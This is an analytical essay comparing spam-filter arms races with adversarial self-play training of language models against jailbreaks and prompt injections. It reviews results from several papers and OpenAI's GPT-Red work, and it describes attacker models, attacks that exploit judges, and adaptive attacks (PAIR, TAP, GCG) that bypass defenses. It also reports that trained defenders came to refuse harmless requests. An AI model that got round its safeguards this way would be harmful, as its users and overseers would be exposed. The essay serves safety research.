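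Kanich and colleagues strongly warn other researchers not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere. The rate is based on only 28 sales, and allowing for chance alone, the true average for a campaign of this size could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 40. The rate also comes from a single campaign for one kind of product, and repeat customers could have made that campaign more profitable than estimated.

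### When writing costs almost nothing

All of these measurements predate language models that could write a fluent, personal message at very little cost. Cheaper writing would have saved the spammer hardly anything on bulk spam like Storm's. Storm already built a different version of each message from templates and word lists, so disguising the text cost almost nothing in 2008.

A language model could make more difference to the response rate. Storm's mailing lists produced 28 sales. A spammer who paid $80 per million emails would have needed about 570 to break even, which is twenty times as many but still fewer than two per million emails. A language model probably has a larger effect on frauds that depend on a long exchange with the victim, because the attacker's main expense in those is the time of the people writing the replies. These figures are from 2008, so they don't measure how far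 either change has gone by 2026.

Language models also weaken any filter that relies on wording, because attackers can use them to write new text easily. Facebook's reasoning implies that the defender should give more weight to things that a language model doesn't make easier to get, such as established accounts and IP addresses with no record of abuse.

### Whether spammers play an equilibrium

None of this evidence shows that spammers or filters were playing an equilibrium. Testing for a mixed equilibrium requires checking that every tactic in use earns the same, but spam archives record only what spammers sent.

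The spam that spammers sent in early 2010 doesn't look like a best response to the newest filter. Almost half of it belonged to a group of messages that the 2009 release of SpamAssassin detected 99% of the time, and about another fifth to a group that it detected 97% of the time. Other kinds of spam got past that release completely, and a single spammer facing only that filter would have switched to them. But the archive contains messages from many spammers. Some were probably using old software, and many of the mailboxes they targeted had older filters or none, so sending easily detected spam may have been sensible for them.

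Catch rates need similar care. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) that the volume of spam rises and falls irregularly from day to day and week to week, and that its share of all email is hard to calculate even approximately. If a filter steadily catches 95% of spam and the volume doubles, twice as much reaches the inbox. A steady catch rate also doesn't show that the filter is the best available, since another might have caught more with the same rate of false alarms.

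An operator could learn more by changing the filter for a randomly chosen group of users and watching whether attackers began to treat that group differently. This would measure how attackers respond to a filter, which modelers mostly have to assume. The attackers' costs would still be unknown.

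## Language models trained against an attacker model

A company training a chatbot can play both sides of the game, whereas a mail provider has to wait for spammers to respond to a new filter. One language model writes requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and another learns to answer them safely. The training program updates both using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward.

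The attacks are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for its user.

The parts of the game correspond roughly to those of the spam game:

| Spam filter | Language model |
|---|---|
| The filter | The defender model, which answers or refuses |
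| Disguised spam | A harmful request that the attacker model has reworded |
| Legitimate mail | A harmless request, sometimes reworded to look suspicious |
| Missed spam | A harmful answer |
| False alarm | Refusal of a harmless request |
| Cost of disguise | Lost reward if the rewording changes what the request asks for |

The game between a language model and its attacker differs from spam filtering in two ways. First, a filter chooses between two labels, whereas the defending model writes text that may be partly harmful, or safe but useless. Another model, the judge, usually has to score that text. The scores serve as the payoffs, so either player can gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Second, the attacker also tries to get the defender to refuse harmless requests, whereas legitimate senders have no reason to get their own messages blocked. Without these requests, the defender could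 win by refusing everything.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model that plays attacker and defender in turn. The attacker starts from a plain request and rewords it, and the defender sees only the new wording. If h is the reward for avoiding harm and r is the reward for refusing only when appropriate, the defender earns:

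| Request | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | h + r |

The attacker receives the opposite amount, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also receives a reward for keeping the request's original intent, and both roles receive one for correct formatting.

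Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt. Unsafe responses score −1 in this version and safe ones score at least 0. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1.
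3. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the pair was not an equilibrium.

The theorem depends on refusals never scoring below 0. In the table, this requires h to be at least r.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models choose their words partly at random. With random responses, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender whose response is harmful one time in ten and scores 0.5 the rest of the time meets that condition, with an average of 0.35. *MAGIC* (2026) avoids this problem by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A defender that was harmful one time in ten would not meet this requirement, because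 it could do better by dropping the harmful response.

Liu and colleagues argue that their theorem still holds if the rules forbid the defender to refuse harmless requests. But those rules also forbid refusing everything, which step 3 of the proof uses as a fallback. The proof can be repaired by assuming that some permitted defender refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. This is a stronger assumption, because the training is supposed to teach the defender to tell the two apart.

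### How much self-play added

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of requests. Both versions in the table below also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general usefulness. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded on three public tests, and the model names include their size in billions of parameters:

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed / self-play | HarmBench, fixed / self-play | DAN, fixed / self-play |
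|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 15.9 / 16.1 | 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 6.4 | 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 13.7 / 14.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 |

Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, but the results were mixed on HarmBench and slightly worse on DAN. The plain requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so the clearest gain was on the test most closely related to the training data.

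Without the ordinary conversations, self-play had a larger advantage on most of these tests, but both methods made the Qwen models much worse at following everyday instructions. Self-play lowered the 14B model's instruction-following score from 36.9 to about 21.

The fixed set may also be a weak baseline. From the description of the training data, it seems to have consisted of plain requests that no attacker had reworded. If so, the comparison measures the combined benefit of training on disguised requests and training against an attacker that adapts.

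The evidence that both sides need to adapt is stronger in the attacker's results than in the defender's. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence", and their trained models had not reached the equilibrium it describes. At that equilibrium, every prompt would get a safe response, but 37% of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked against the 14B model. The share of harmless responses levelled off near 100% during training because the defender had almost stopped losing to its own attacker, though it remained vulnerable to others.

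### Two models with separate rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as two separate models. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt can't also be a safe defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead uses one model for both roles in a zero-sum game, on the grounds that this stabilises training.

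Paulus and colleagues also reject zero-sum rewards. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They therefore give each side its own goal:

| Original request | Defender earns more for | Attacker earns more for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steering to safe, related information | A response that complies |
| Harmless | A response that complies | Steering away from the request |

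Gibberish now helps neither side. An attacker's rewording that changes the meaning of a request automatically loses to one that preserves it. The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models compare responses more reliably than they score them.

Each player also incurs a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its starting model. The penalty gives each player's problem a single best solution, and Paulus and colleagues conclude that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. For any two responses to the same prompt, the equilibrium defender's odds are:

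odds of safe over harmful = starting odds × (judge's odds)^(1/β)

The experiments set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a safe or a harmful response. If the judge prefers the safe one 90% of the time, or by odds of 9 to 1, the defender's equilibrium odds of giving it are about 3.5 billion to 1. But the equilibrium guarantees safety only where the judge reliably prefers the safe response. If the judge prefers it only 55% of the time, the defender still gives the harmful response about 12% of the time.

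The uniqueness result makes two further assumptions. The first is that the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted separately, whereas changing a neural network's weights affects its responses to many prompts at once. The second is that the equilibrium defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the reworded version. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each, so the defender can no longer choose a response without considering the attacker's strategy. The spam filter of 2004 had the same difficulty when inferring what a message had looked like before the spammer disguised it.

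### The attacker's share of the gain

Paulus and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker learns the required format but doesn't improve its attacks. They made other changes to the method as well, with these attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
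| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

(The figures aren't comparable with those in the earlier table, because the two papers judged harmfulness differently.)

Training against an attacker that also learns halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judging method and averaging the weights both mattered more. In the full method, each player generates its training examples with a running average of its recent weights instead of its latest weights, so neither reacts fully to the other's last change. The convergence results for averaged strategies in zero-sum games don't apply here, though, because averaging a network's weights isn't the same as averaging its strategies.

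The safer models also refused more harmless requests. The share of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks that the models answered fell only from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to its attacker, which was probably too weak to produce the full range of harmless requests that look suspicious, so the defender had little chance to learn to accept the missing wordings.

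Paulus and colleagues derive the equilibrium but don't test whether training reaches it. The reward curves for their main versions were stable, and each run stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours. Stable rewards are weak evidence of equilibrium, since rewards can settle while strategies keep changing. A more direct test would be to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it until the attacker stops improving.

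### When the attacker stops exploring

A linear classifier in adversarial training can keep reversing itself, but several papers report a different failure when an attacker and a defender are both language models and train together. According to *DACE* (2026), the attacker tends to settle on a few successful tactics, and the defender forgets how to handle older ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also reports that joint training tends to reduce the variety of attacks, and that this may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar ones.

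*DACE* measures the variety of attacks as their entropy divided by the largest possible entropy. If there are 64 tactics and the attacker uses four of them equally often, the result is log 4 / log 64, or one third. The method rewards the attacker for variety and keeps a pool of past attacks for the defender to train on. Li and colleagues kept past evasions of their classifier for a similar reason.

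*CHASE* (2026) followed three rounds of alternating attack and retraining. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the attacks' average score for convincingness fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. The attacker needed more attempts and could no longer get past the defender while preserving the original intent. A success rate is therefore weak evidence about a defender without a measure of what the attacks still achieve.

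### OpenAI's continuing loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for a released product. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained an attacker model to find prompt injections that work against the agent. When the attacker model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and strengthens other safeguards, such as monitoring. OpenAI also adds techniques it sees outside attackers using to the loop. By December 2025, it had released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users.

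The internal attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can test an attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before trying again. OpenAI hopes this will help it find attacks before outsiders do. But it doesn't expect the contest to end, and writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Much like Facebook, it aims to keep making attacks harder to carry out. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update.

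*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) reports more detailed results for OpenAI's later attacker model, also called GPT-Red. The attacker earns a reward for each valid attack, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

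In a smaller controlled run, the attacker repeatedly found an approach that worked, then moved on to another once the defender learned to resist it. Its success rate dipped each time the defender caught up. There are signs that both models improved overall, even though the exchange resembles the one between spammers and filters. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. In a two-step cycle like that of 2004, successive attackers' success against any one version of the defender would have risen and fallen. The defender's resistance to attacks it hadn't trained on also rose fairly steadily, and ended higher than it did with attackers that didn't learn.

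The run made progress but may not have been close to an equilibrium, because new types of attack were still appearing late in training. When the researchers used only one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow set of tactics, so they trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test built around scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. On groups of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the group. OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest test of injections placed directly in a user's message, GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

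The loop of attack and defense continues after release. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it will run automated attacks continuously while the model is in use. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

### Attackers outside the training run

The case for self-play is that it searches for the defender's current weaknesses instead of relying on a list of old ones. If training continued until the attacker could find nothing better, the defender would be safe against every attack within that attacker's reach. But outside attackers may have attacks that the attacker model can't produce, and if any of these works better, the equilibrium of the training game won't hold outside it. The equilibrium with cue C had the same weakness.

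Paulus and colleagues' results show how much an attacker's range can matter. Their penalty for moving away from the starting model deliberately keeps the attacker to natural language. They then ran established attack programs against the finished defenders. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, produce readable text, while GCG can produce strings that make no sense to a person. The success rates were:

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
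|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

Training helped against all three programs, so the defenders had learned more than how to beat the attackers they trained against. But GCG, whose text least resembled what those attackers could write, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues reply that a separate filter can catch unreadable text. This is reasonable for a complete system, though the filter would be another classifier for attackers to study.

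*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broadens the critics' case, finding that stronger, adaptive attacks can bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The record of image defences is a similar reason to distrust a defence tested only against its designers' attacks.

Wallace and colleagues report some contrary evidence. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human experts had in the contest scenarios, and GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the contest's collection, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't tailor them to it. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and acknowledge that people may find new situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't covered.
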